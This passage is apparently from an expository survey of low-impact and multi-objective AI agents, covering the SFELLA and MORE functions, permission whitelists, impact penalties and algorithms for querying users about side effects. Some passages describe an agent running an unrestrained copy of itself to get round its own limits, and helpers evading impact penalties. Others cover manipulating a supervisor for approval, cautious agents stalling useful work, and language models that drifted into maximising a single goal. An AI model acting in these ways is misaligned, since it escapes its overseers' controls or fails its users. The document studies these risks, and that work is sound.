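Gains therefore count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. The ten boxes in D add ln 11 ≈ 2.4, and the vase and the wall subtract about 1.72 each, for a total of −1.0. B's four boxes add ln 5 ≈ 1.6, so B scores highest. Even standing idle scores higher than D.

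This is still a soft constraint, because D would overtake B if it delivered about 155 boxes. A, which breaks four vases, would need around 10²⁴, so in practice the robot would never choose it. Smith and colleagues compare SFELLA with an older function called MORE, −e⁻ˣ, which can't rise above zero. Under MORE, D could never beat B, because even unlimited boxes would add less to the score than one broken vase takes away.

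The result depends heavily on the units, however. If the owner scores each vase and wall as −0.1 instead of −1, SFELLA gives D about 2.2 and B still 1.6, so the robot hurries. Smith and colleagues designed the function for scores mostly between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each goal's scores to fit, but they did not test the rescaling.

### Fifty constraints at once

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how each plan will turn out. Suppose instead that it has 50 constraints and a plan that meets each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The plan meets all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so it fails the conjunction about two times in five.

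For 50 independent constraints to hold together with probability 0.99, each would have to hold with probability of about 0.9998, which allows one failure in 5,000. The joint probability also depends on how often failures coincide. If each constraint held with probability 0.99, the plan would succeed 99% of the time if all the failures happened together, and 50% of the time if no two ever did. A weighted sum doesn't reflect this difference, because the expected number of violations is 0.5 in every case.

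A designer who demands 95% confidence that every constraint will hold would rule this plan out. Standing still in a static room doesn't risk breaking a constraint, so adding constraints tends to favor doing nothing, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. With enough goals, every useful action may look bad on at least one of them.

They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when its cautious rule vetoes the action that a plain sum would choose and it has no other usable plan. In the box example, SFELLA vetoes D, but the robot can still carry out B, so it needn't ask. If B were impossible, SFELLA would leave the robot idle even though D would have the highest sum, so the robot would ask its owner. This seems a sensible use of the owner's time, although a robot with 50 strict constraints might ask many questions.

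### Experiments with bottles, doors and boxes

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave agents a task reward and a separate reward for leaving the environment alone. They describe their work as the first to treat impact explicitly as a multi-objective problem. They tried several rules based on lexicographic order and compared the agents with an ordinary Q-learning agent that had only the task reward. They kept a hidden score, as in Leike and colleagues' grid worlds.

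Their second reward comes from a potential, a number attached to each state that falls as the state becomes more disturbed. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential. These changes add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so the agent loses a point for opening a door and regains it for closing the door again. The designer doesn't have to list harms, but this reward has the same weakness as Weld and Etzioni's restore rule, since the agent receives no net penalty for a disturbance it later undoes.

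The thresholded agents could balance the two goals, but during learning some stopped doing anything useful when they came too close to the safety threshold. Vamplew and colleagues also found that errors in the agents' estimates interfered with these rules, a problem that Ding and colleagues later studied.

Smith and colleagues reran the four tasks with their own functions, a plain sum, and a thresholded agent that applies its threshold only to disturbance. In the bottle tasks, the agent carries two bottles down a short corridor. If it takes both at once, it may drop one, with a 10% chance on each of the three tiles in between. It earns 25 points per bottle delivered and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score also deducts 50 points for each bottle left on the floor. In one version a dropped bottle breaks, and in the other the agent can pick it up.

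In the doors task, the agent can walk around through a corridor or take a shortcut through doors, which it should close behind it. The box task resembles the one in Leike and colleagues' grid worlds. The quickest way to push the box traps it in a corner, while a slower way is reversible.

Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 more. The researchers repeated the whole experiment 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during learning and then after it.

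| Task | Thresholded order | SFELLA | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81, then 36.00 | 6.54, then 36.00 | 1.48, then 27.42 |
| Doors | 3.87, then 43.00 | 4.38, then 43.00 | −0.47, then 25.00 |
| Box in the way | 10.76, then 40.00 | −10.29, then 4.36 | −14.97, then −4.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09, then 43.63 | 27.99, then 43.64 | 28.76, then 43.70 |

The sum did badly wherever a shortcut caused lasting damage. In the box task, judging by the scores, the quick route earned 46 task points and the safe one 40. The quick route lost only 1 point for disturbance, so its total was still higher, at 45 to 40. Where bottles didn't break, the sum was marginally the best of the three, because little caution was needed.

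SFELLA did better than the thresholded agent during learning on three of the four tasks. The difference was clearest in the breakable bottles task, where the thresholded agent sometimes picked up both bottles while exploring. It couldn't put one down, and the risk of dropping one if it walked on, about 27% over the three tiles, was too high, so it stayed put. In some repetitions, its task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. The problem faded as the agent explored less and stopped picking up two bottles. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so its agent kept moving. Where disturbance is a real safety limit, though, Smith and colleagues think the thresholded agent's priorities are probably right.

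The box task is a serious exception. According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA reaches the same optimal performance after learning, but here it scored 4.36 against 40. If every run ended at either −4 or 40, that average means only 19 of the 100 runs learned the safe route. The agent seems to have failed to learn the values it needed. The formula itself doesn't seem to be at fault, since applied to the final totals it scores the safe route higher, at ln 41 ≈ 3.7 against ln 47 − 1.72 ≈ 2.1 for the quick one. Smith and colleagues suggest that in this task it may be especially important to get the disturbance goal right before pursuing the other one.

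The squared-violation rule also failed on the box and the doors, with the same final scores as the plain sum. The rule requires violation scores of zero or below, but a potential gives a positive score for undoing damage. Squaring turns a score of +1 into a penalty of 1, so the agent has a reason to leave the door open.

Next, the researchers multiplied one of the two rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. Changing the scale of the task reward made no difference to the thresholded agent's final scores on doors, breakable bottles or the box, as expected, because it considers the task only once disturbance is acceptable. When they shrank the disturbance reward to a tenth, the thresholded agent left the doors open and scored 25, presumably because a violation of −0.1 clears a threshold meant for −1. SFELLA still scored 43 on doors after this change. In the box task, the same change left every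 agent at −4. Smith and colleagues had predicted that SFELLA would cope better with such changes, and they call the support for this mixed.

To test whether SFELLA learns faster because it responds to small changes, they also rounded the scores before applying the formula. On breakable bottles, rounding the task score to the nearest whole number made little difference, but rounding it to the nearest 100 lowered the average from about 6.5 to −40. This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, because the task is worth at most 50 points and rounding to the nearest 100 removes nearly all of that score.

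The last experiment had three goals: food, drink and gold. Food and drink ran down while the agent was elsewhere, but gold did not. In an earlier version without gold, an agent using a plain sum settled on a single resource, while agents using MORE and SFELLA alternated between food and drink. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent gave up a little food and drink to spend about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, while the MORE agent spent 40. If the other two goals had been to avoid harm, such as breaking vases, the MORE agent's indifference to gold might have been preferable.

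These are all tiny worlds with two or three goals, so they can't show how either approach would handle fifty goals. But the hidden scores show that the choice of rule can determine whether an agent does lasting damage, even when every agent receives the same rewards.

### What one reward function cannot express

A designer might hope to avoid special rules by writing one clever reward function, with the conjunction already built in. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that she usually can't. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If one such reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, then that rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum:

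R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

The minimum, the lexicographic order and the constrained rule all fail this test, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy already satisfies.

We can see why with plans A and B and a limit of one broken vase on average. If the robot always chooses B, it delivers four boxes. If it chooses A a quarter of the time, it delivers more and just meets the limit, so this policy ranks above always choosing B. If it chooses A half the time, it breaks two vases on average, so this policy ranks below always choosing B. The ranking therefore rises and then falls as A becomes more frequent. That can't happen under a single reward, because the value of a random mixture is then the weighted average of the values of A and B.

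Skalse and Abate give a different intuition for the minimum. Suppose each action earns a point toward one of two goals. The best next action depends on which goal is behind, and therefore on what the agent has already done. A reward for the current state and action doesn't include that history unless someone adds it to the state.

The result concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer already knows which policy she wants, and it always takes the same action in the same state, she can write a single reward that makes it the best one. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test because an agent in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They also point out that most programs that learn rewards from people assume a single reward of this type, and so will misrepresent conjunctive preferences.

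They prove a similar limit for caution about risk. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, a designer can't take one reward and write a second whose total always equals, for example, the logarithm of the first one's total. A designer who wants diminishing returns on the total has to build them into the learning method.

A third result covers goals about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any particular environment, some ordinary reward expresses this goal, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return. She would need to know the environment in detail beforehand, which she hoped to avoid by using a learning agent. Specialised algorithms, including some methods for avoiding side effects, can handle many of these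 tasks.

### Goals with an upper limit

All the rules so far, apart from the squared distance in the table, treat more boxes as better. But most of the things that people and animals need have a best amount. Too little food is bad, and so is too much, even for the purpose that food serves. Biologists call the process of keeping such quantities near their best values homeostasis. A bounded, or homeostatic, goal penalises an agent for deviating from a target in either direction:

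reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)².

If the owner needs exactly four boxes moved and nothing damaged, the target is (4, 0, 0). With weights of 1, B scores 0, idling scores −16, and D scores −38, mostly because it delivers six boxes too many. B scores higher than D for targets up to about seven boxes, and D scores higher above that. Negative goals fit the formula easily, since their target is zero disturbance.

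One argument for such goals is that they give an agent no reason for extreme behavior. An agent that has made the hundred paperclips it was asked for has no reason to make more. Squaring the shortfall on each goal makes one large failure count more than several small ones, so the agent has a reason to work on whichever goal is furthest from being met. With less to gain from any one goal, it should also have less reason to resist interruption.

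Some goals, such as earning money or guarding against future risks, have no natural upper limit. The proposal is to use diminishing returns for these goals, as economists do, so that each further gain counts for less. The same applies to safety checks, because an agent that wanted to be completely certain it had never harmed anybody could spend all its resources on checking.

An agent can have moderate goals and still pursue them immoderately. For example, an agent might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and also be lazy, meaning that it prefers to avoid effort. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make the count slightly more certain. But it could rent a server and run a copy of its program without the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, which gives the original agent a small benefit for almost no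 effort. Giving the agent other goals may not help, because it can pursue those itself while the copy builds the fortress.

Defenders of bounded goals reply that a well-designed agent would have many goals, and would count its helper's side effects against those goals as if it had caused the effects itself. The helper should also have diminishing returns, so that it stops strengthening the walls once other things matter more. And an order for 100 paperclips rarely means that the bin must contain 100 forever, since somebody will probably come to collect them. The defenders accept that an agent might build a strong optimiser anyway, and they describe bounded goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

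This reply works if the helper damages something that one of the agent's goals covers. If the damage falls on something that nobody listed, the original agent has no reason to hold the helper back. The formula itself doesn't prevent this either. Squared error has a best possible value, but an agent that maximises it will still accept any improvement that costs nothing, however small. (Helpers can also be a way round an impact penalty, which is a separate difficulty.)

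Some researchers therefore want to drop maximising altogether. *Aspiration Based Non Maximizing AI Agent Designs*, from the SatisfIA project, starts from the risks of building very general AI agents that maximise an objective function. The alternative is to give the agent a target range and let it accept any plan whose result falls within that range. With a range of three to five boxes and no damage, the robot would accept B and reject the other three plans. Once the result was certain enough, the robot would gain nothing from a helper that made it more certain.

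A range needs the same care as a limit. If the range covers only the average number of boxes, the robot could choose A 40% of the time and stand idle otherwise. It would average four boxes, well within the range, and break 1.6 vases an hour. So the damage needs its own range, and the owner has to specify whether that range applies to every run or only on average. An agent that accepts anything in the range also has no particular reason to avoid building a helper.

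Telling an agent about bounded goals in words may not be enough. In 2025, researchers gave language models long-running tasks with targets to maintain or several goals to balance. The models often began well, and some did well until the end. In other runs, they later began to ignore the targets and push a quantity as high as it would go, or they pursued one goal and neglected the rest. They usually didn't recover. The errors consistently resembled maximising a single goal, so the researchers don't think the models had simply lost track of the conversation. Newer models may do better, but a short test wouldn't show whether they do, because these failures appeared only after the models had been doing the task correctly for some time.

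## Turning a list of permissions into negative goals

Someone has to write the goals before the rules for combining them can apply. Negative goals are harder to write because a house contains far more things to leave alone than to change. With a permission whitelist, the designer instead lists the few changes the agent may make, and a program turns every other change it can describe into a negative goal.

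### From permissions to prohibitions

The designer describes the world by features, each of which has one value at any moment. For example, a door is open or closed, and a vase is whole or broken. A change consists of a feature φ, its old value v and its new value v′. The whitelist W is the set of permitted changes. For every possible change (φ, v → v′) that is not in W, the program generates the negative goal "do not change φ from v to v′". A plan succeeds only if it completes the task and satisfies every negative goal.

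Suppose a cleaning robot may turn dirty floor into clean floor, and may open and close doors. Its owner mentions nothing else.

| Feature | Permitted changes | Negative goals the program writes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | dirty → clean | clean → dirty |
| Door | open → closed, closed → open | none |
| Vase | none | whole → broken, broken → whole |
| Carpet | none | clean → dirty, dirty → clean |
| Cat | none | indoors → outdoors, outdoors → indoors |

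Five features with two values each can change in ten ways. The owner permits three of them, so the program writes seven negative goals. The robot's position and battery level change whenever it works, so she has to permit those changes too. She didn't have to think of the vase, the carpet or the cat. Some of the seven goals are odd. For example, she would probably be glad if the robot cleaned the carpet, but she can permit that later.

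The saving grows with the size of the model. A feature with m values can change in m(m − 1) ways, so a house with 20 features of five values each allows 400 changes. Permitting ten of them leaves 390 negative goals. Most of these will concern things the robot never goes near, so they don't each carry their own risk of failure, unlike the fifty constraints.

A whitelist also specifies the direction of each change it permits. The robot may make a dirty floor clean, but not a clean floor dirty. Weld and Etzioni's paired rule protects both a statement and its negation, so it forbids both changes.

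### What a forgotten entry costs

If the owner forgets to permit moving chairs, the robot cleans around them and leaves crumbs underneath. She sees the crumbs and adds the permission. If she had instead listed prohibitions and forgotten to forbid mopping the carpet, the robot could mop it, and she would find out afterwards.

Suppose that, of the 400 possible changes, 40 are harmless and 360 are not, and that a designer overlooks 5% of whatever she tries to list. Her whitelist would lack two harmless changes. Her list of prohibitions would lack 18 harmful ones. TurnTrout (2018), in *Worrying about the Vase*, claims that a gap in a whitelist costs the agent some opportunities but does not make it unsafe. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher.)

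This seems right for a cleaning robot, where the worst result of too much caution is a dirty floor. It's less reassuring for a robot that brings somebody medicine, because a missing permission to open the bathroom cabinet is dangerous. The claim also covers only missing entries, and a designer can just as easily add a wrong entry. If she permits "carpet: clean → wet" without thinking about the silk rug, the whitelist protects the rug no better than a list of prohibitions would.

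The program can write negative goals only about features in its model. If the model has no feature for the cat, the whitelist generates no goal about the cat, and the robot can lose it just as it could without a whitelist. Klassen and colleagues' cases of missing and misleading vocabulary therefore apply to whitelists as well.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The table includes the cat, and "indoors → outdoors" is on the list of forbidden changes. But the robot is allowed to open doors. It opens the front door to sweep the step, and the cat walks out.

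Whether the robot has broken a negative goal depends on how the program checks the goal. If the program checks only the immediate effect of each action, every goal holds, because opening the door changed only the door. If it checks whether the cat would have stayed in without the robot, the robot is at fault, but it could have avoided this only by predicting what the cat would do. If it requires only that the cat be indoors, the robot also has a reason to interfere with the owner by stopping them from letting the cat out.

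Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, give the same example of a cat escaping through a door that an agent left open. They suggest conditional permissions, such as letting the agent leave interior doors open as long as the exterior doors stay shut. They also consider making a door "revertible", meaning that the agent may open it but must close it before the task ends. Making the front door revertible would not protect the cat, because it could escape in the few seconds before the agent closed the door.

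Adding conditions to the permissions helps, but it brings back work that the whitelist was meant to remove. The owner has to think of the cat to write "keep the exterior doors shut". With ten two-valued features, permission to change one could depend on which of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations the other nine are in.

Permitted changes to a single object can also form a chain. Suppose the robot may move paper from the floor to the bin, and from the bin to the street for collection. A letter that blows off the table then ends up with the refuse collectors, although nobody permitted the robot to throw letters away. Permitting a → b and b → c also permits a → c for any agent that can pass through b. A designer can have a program list everything reachable by such chains and review the list before the robot starts work. This would reveal the problem with the letter, but not the one with the cat unless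 the model also describes what cats do near open doors.

### Permissions tied to competence

An owner may be happy to let a robot move her vase, but not if the robot is clumsy. One version of whitelisting, from about 2008, therefore bases permissions on competence. On a natural reading, the robot may make a change once it has shown that it can do so reliably. For example, a robot that has washed a thousand mugs without chipping one may wash mugs, but it may not yet handle crystal.

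The same proposal makes reversibility, or keeping future options open, the agent's primary goal and ranks every task below it. This should prevent some of the harms that a plain whitelist allows. For example, the whitelist permits opening the front door, but a robot that foresaw the cat getting lost would keep the door shut, whatever its cleaning instructions were, because a lost cat is hard to get back.

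Applied strictly, the ranking has the same problem as any lexicographic order without thresholds. A robot that always put reversibility first would rarely get to its task, and it would never crack an egg, because that can't be undone. A similar but less strict 2025 account of negative goals treats low impact, open options and human autonomy as goals of leaving things as they are. It squares the size of each violation, so the task can outweigh small violations, while large ones act almost like hard constraints. For special cases, it keeps safety strictly above the task but lets the agent trade one safety goal against another.

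This would allow the omelette, since breaking one egg is a small loss of options. But squaring leaves a violation of size 1 unchanged, so the designer would have to score an irreplaceable vase well above 1 to protect it.

### Learning a whitelist from observed changes

TurnTrout proposes an agent that learns its whitelist by watching videos. The agent first divides a scene into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object might be, such as 0.5 for a chair, 0.3 for a phone and 0.2 for a computer. Its supervisor then shows it videos of agents making acceptable changes, and it records each changed object's class before and after. If a video shows dirty tiles becoming clean, the agent adds "dirty tile → clean tile" to the whitelist.

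When the agent later acts, it compares each object's class probabilities before and after the action. It receives a penalty proportional to the probability that moved between classes in ways not on the list. Suppose it first gives an object 0.9 for "vase" and 0.1 for "shards", and after a collision gives it 0.2 and 0.8. The penalty is then proportional to 0.7, the probability that moved from "vase" to "shards". The agent scales the penalty down when the shift could be sensor noise. The penalty is subtracted from the agent's existing reward, so this whitelist is a soft constraint.

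Classes are a coarse way to describe change. Many learning systems instead represent each object as a point z in a space where similar objects lie close together, called a latent space. For these systems, the agent records the start and end points of each change it observes, and measures how far a new change from z₁ to z₂ is from the nearest recorded one:

dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)],

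where d is ordinary distance and the minimum runs over all the changes on the whitelist. Suppose dirty tiles lie at (0, 0) and clean tiles at (3, 0), and cleaning a tile is the only listed change. Cleaning a slightly different tile, from (0, 1) to (3, 1), scores 1 + 1 = 2. Breaking a vase, from (10, 0) to (10, 5), scores 10 + 8.6 = 18.6. Dirtying a clean tile scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the direction still counts.

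Applied literally, the formula wrongly gives a vase that stays at (10, 0) a score of 10 + 7 = 17, nearly as much as one that breaks. TurnTrout suggests picturing each listed change as a one-way wormhole. To fix the flaw, the score could be the length of the shorter route from z₁ to z₂, either through a wormhole or straight there. An object that doesn't move would then score 0, and the vase that breaks would score 5.

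The latent version fills gaps in the list, which is useful for tiles the agent has never seen. But it also weakens the caution a whitelist is meant to provide. If a faded pattern on a rug lies close to "dirty tile" in the latent space, the agent will treat scrubbing the pattern off much like cleaning the floor.

The tests used the version with classes. An ordinary Q-learning agent and one with a whitelist each ran through 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 × 5 cells. Both earned reward for reaching the goal quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking things. The whitelist agent received each object's true class with noise added. The ordinary agent broke over 80 vases. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelist agent finished every world without breaking anything. As the noise increased, it failed up to 10 of the worlds but still broke almost nothing, so its mistakes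 in these tests usually came from being too cautious. Because the agent was given these noisy classes, the tests leave out the much harder job of recognising objects and changes in a camera image.

### Where learned whitelists fail

Many of the weaknesses TurnTrout lists come from describing the world as a set of objects with classes. The agent has to distinguish an object that has left its view from one that has vanished, and to realise that objects go on affecting each other when it isn't looking. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive erases the data, but there is no penalty because the drive is still classed as a hard drive. An agent that changes how it describes the world may also change what it counts as damage. If "floor → tiles" is unlisted, the agent won't break up a tiled floor, but if it later comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles, removing them no longer looks like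 that change.

The allowance for noise creates another gap. A change that happens slowly enough shifts the agent's beliefs only slightly at each step, and the agent may dismiss every shift as noise. For example, a plant might die of thirst over three weeks without ever triggering a penalty.

Commenters on the post also objected that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to care whether all the vases fall over after it finishes. They added that if the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent has a reason to hold everything still, including things other people are about to change. TurnTrout calls such an agent clingy and regards this as a fundamental problem for impact measures in general. One commenter suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing.

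A penalty on changed beliefs can also give the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. If the agent walks closer to what it took for a vase and sees that it is a lamp, its probabilities shift although nothing in the room has changed. TurnTrout noticed this difficulty too, but treats it as part of the wider problem of getting agents to want an accurate picture of the world. A designer could try to separate what the agent has learned from what it has done, but that requires a model of causes as well as a list of classes.

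Even a complete and accurate whitelist could leave people in a tolerable but poor situation, because the agent would never make improvements that nobody had listed. TurnTrout suggests letting the agent propose additions when many good plans are blocked because they require an unlisted change. The agent should be indifferent to whether the supervisor agrees, since wanting approval would give it a reason to manipulate her. He expects whitelisting to help in the short and medium term but doubts that it will work for much more capable systems.

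### Asking about the features nobody listed

Zhang, Durfee and Singh also let the agent ask for permissions, and worked out which questions it should ask. The agent divides the features of its world into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own location, and it must never change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user would let it change unknown features, so it plans as if they were locked.

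The agent finds its plan by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. The agent then solves

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 whenever a locked or unknown feature in s differs from its starting value.

A further constraint keeps x consistent with the transition rule. Like dont-disturb, the requirement is a hard constraint on every state the plan might reach. If the model includes the cat's habits, the requirement would also keep the cat inside, because a plan that opened the front door might reach a state where the cat is outside.

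TurnTrout claims several advantages for his own method over this one. It doesn't need a complete model of the world, and it lets the agent make an unlisted change in return for a large reward and act even when no perfect outcome is possible. He also asks how the agent would decide whether a door is "open" when it is slightly ajar. But the owner of an irreplaceable vase may well prefer a constraint that reward can't outweigh.

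In the running example from the 2018 paper, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. Other routes go through a doorway, past two boxes that might contain something fragile, and through a second door. There is also a third box and a third door that no sensible route would disturb. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the closed doors. Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could matter.

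An algorithm called DomPolicies does this by locking features step by step:

1. With no unknown features locked, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves the first box and opens the second door, so both of these are relevant.
3. With the carpet and the first box locked, the best plan moves the second box instead.
4. With both boxes locked as well as the carpet, the best plan walks around the boxes and opens the second door.

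The algorithm continues until it finds no new relevant features and has considered every way of locking the ones it has found. This example has four relevant features, so there are 16 combinations. But if a plan is best with some features locked, it stays best when the robot also locks features that the plan doesn't touch, so the algorithm has to solve only five of the 16. The robot never needs to ask about the third box or the third door. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every plan that could be the best safe one under some set of answers. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

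### Choosing the question with the smallest worst-case regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. Let F be the set of features that are really free, and let u(q, F) be the value of the best safe plan after the robot has asked about the features in q. The maximum regret is

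MR(q) = max [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)], over every other question q′ of the same size and every possible F,

and the robot asks the question for which this is smallest.

A small example shows why the obvious question may be a poor one. Suppose the robot has four routes:

| Route | Permissions needed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet, pushing a box aside | carpet, box | 5 |
| Over the carpet, around the box | carpet | 6 |
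| Through the door | door | 9 |
| The long way round | none | 20 |

The robot may ask about two features. The fastest route needs the carpet and the box, so a greedy robot would ask about those. If the user forbids both but would have permitted the door, the robot takes 20 minutes when it could have taken 9, a regret of 11 minutes. If it asks about the box and the door, the worst case is that the user would permit the carpet and the box but not the door. The robot then takes 20 minutes instead of 5, a regret of 15 minutes. It should ask about the carpet and the door, because its regret is then at most one minute, which occurs when the user would have let it push the box aside.

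With many features, checking every question takes too long. The algorithm MMRQ-k starts with one question and finds the answers and alternative plan that an adversary would choose to maximize the robot's regret. If the first question is about the carpet and the box, the adversary chooses the route through the door, so the algorithm adds the door to its pool of candidates. It then evaluates the other questions it can form from the pool, skipping any that are provably no better than one it has already evaluated. It stops when the adversary's plans add nothing new to the pool. If n carpets offer successively worse shortcuts, the algorithm needs to consider only the first three to find the best pair to ask about.

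Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets in random positions. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other cell had a random penalty between 0 and 1. The left column and top row had no carpets, so there was always one safe route. Over 1,500 trials, they scored each method's question from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (useless).

MMRQ-k found a minimax-regret question in every case and took much less computation than checking every possible question. A greedy method adapted from earlier work often did as well when the robot could ask about only one or two features. It fell behind when the robot could ask about more, and did better again when the robot could ask about nearly all of them, since any method then covers most of what matters. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In another test, the user had a fixed probability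 of permitting each feature. MMRQ-k still did better on average, except when the user was almost certain to agree or to refuse.

A poor choice of question can't make this robot unsafe, because the robot acts only on permissions it has received. A designer can therefore use rough shortcuts to choose questions and lose only efficiency. The safety of the final plan still depends on an accurate model and correct answers. The method also assumes that permission for one feature is independent of permission for another, so when a user says that one box is fragile, the robot learns nothing about the other boxes.

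### When there is no safe plan to start from

The robot in the 2018 experiments always had a safe route to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop this assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Standing still would satisfy every negative goal, so they also require the robot to reach its goal. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it has permission for a complete plan or can prove that no safe plan exists, which it then reports to the user. It starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

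Suppose one plan changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The user permits feature 1 with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A robot that first asks about a feature the user is most likely to permit would start with feature 2 or 3 and need 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about feature 1 first, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

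The method scores each question on its expected progress toward both proving that no safe plan exists and finding one. The proof requires a locked feature in every plan. Finding a safe plan requires a free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all the plans. Here those sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is in one of the two blocking sets and in both plans, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each.

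This score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan is unlikely. If the user permits feature 1 with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the score ranks feature 1 first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. A score that also estimates how likely a safe plan is takes more computation, but it ranks feature 2 or 3 first and lowers the average to 2.09.

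With either score, the robot asked close to the fewest possible questions in 200 trials at each of several sizes, on 6 × 6 grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, and using either score took far less time. On 10 × 10 grids with 40 carpets, computing the optimal question was infeasible, and the score that takes more computation again came closest to the performance of a robot that knew all the answers beforehand. The number of questions is encouraging, but every user gave correct answers about features that the user and robot understood in the same way.

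### Learning what people would permit

People can also show a robot what they object to. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the agent's model leaves out the damage. The agent can learn from the user's feedback, or someone can prevent the damage by changing the environment, for example by rolling up the rug.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) combines several kinds of feedback. A person can approve or reject an action, correct the robot as it works, say which of two actions is safer, or demonstrate a safe action. The robot can also compare the results of its actions with where the person is looking. The robot then trains a program to predict whether an action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. In the paper's example, breaking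 a vase is mild harm on a carpet and severe harm on a hard floor.

The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It chooses which kind of feedback to request based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the person would need, and how likely she is to answer. In simulations of four settings, this reduced the feedback the robot needed to learn to avoid side effects.

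The robot begins by assuming that none of its actions cause harm, which is the opposite of a whitelist's default. It treats any action it hasn't yet asked about as safe, so it can cause harm where feedback is missing. Some kinds of feedback partly reverse this default. When a person corrects the robot, it treats every action other than the correction as unacceptable in that state, like a whitelist with one entry. This can be too strict, since other actions may also have been acceptable. The method also assumes that answers are immediate and accurate.

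*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) keeps the cautious default without asking questions. Its method, CoCoRL, starts from demonstrations known to be safe and totals each relevant feature in each demonstration. If the unknown safety rules are limits on expected totals, any mixture of safe demonstrations is also safe. Suppose one safe demonstration makes two scuffs on the wall and no splashes, and another makes no scuffs and four splashes. A policy that averages one scuff and two splashes is halfway between them, so it must satisfy the same limits, but a policy that averages two scuffs and four splashes might not.

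The robot may choose any policy within the region that the demonstrations span, and treats everything outside it as forbidden. Because this whitelists whole policies instead of single changes, it avoids the problem of permitted steps adding up to harm, at least for the totals it measures. It also rules out safe behavior that nobody demonstrated. The limits apply only to averages, so individual runs can still far exceed them.

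For software agents, the permissions that are hard to decide often concern personal data, such as whether a travel tool may see a passport number for a domestic flight. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that constant requests for permission would defeat the purpose of an automatic assistant. They asked 205 people which data they would share in a range of situations, and built a program that predicts each person's decisions from their own earlier choices and those of similar people.

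The program was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's earlier choices, and a record of just one to four requests improved this by 10.8%. When the program acted only on predictions it was confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left other decisions unmade.

An agent could use such predictions to fill in a whitelist and ask the user about doubtful cases. A predicted permission gives weaker protection than one the user has granted, because a wrong "yes" lets through a change she would have refused. Accuracy counts a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally, but the case for a whitelist is that a wrong "yes" is worse. The participants' own choices were also an imperfect standard, since Wu and colleagues found that people often granted too much or too little.

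## Disturbed compared with what: choosing a baseline

A more general negative goal needs no whitelist. It asks the agent to do its task while disturbing the world as little as possible. Researchers usually write this goal as an impact penalty, which they subtract from the agent's reward. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2018, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁).

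Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β sets how many task points are deducted for each unit of disturbance. The penalty is a soft constraint, so with a suitable β the robot walks round the vase but can still break eggs to make an omelette.

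### A vase on a conveyor belt

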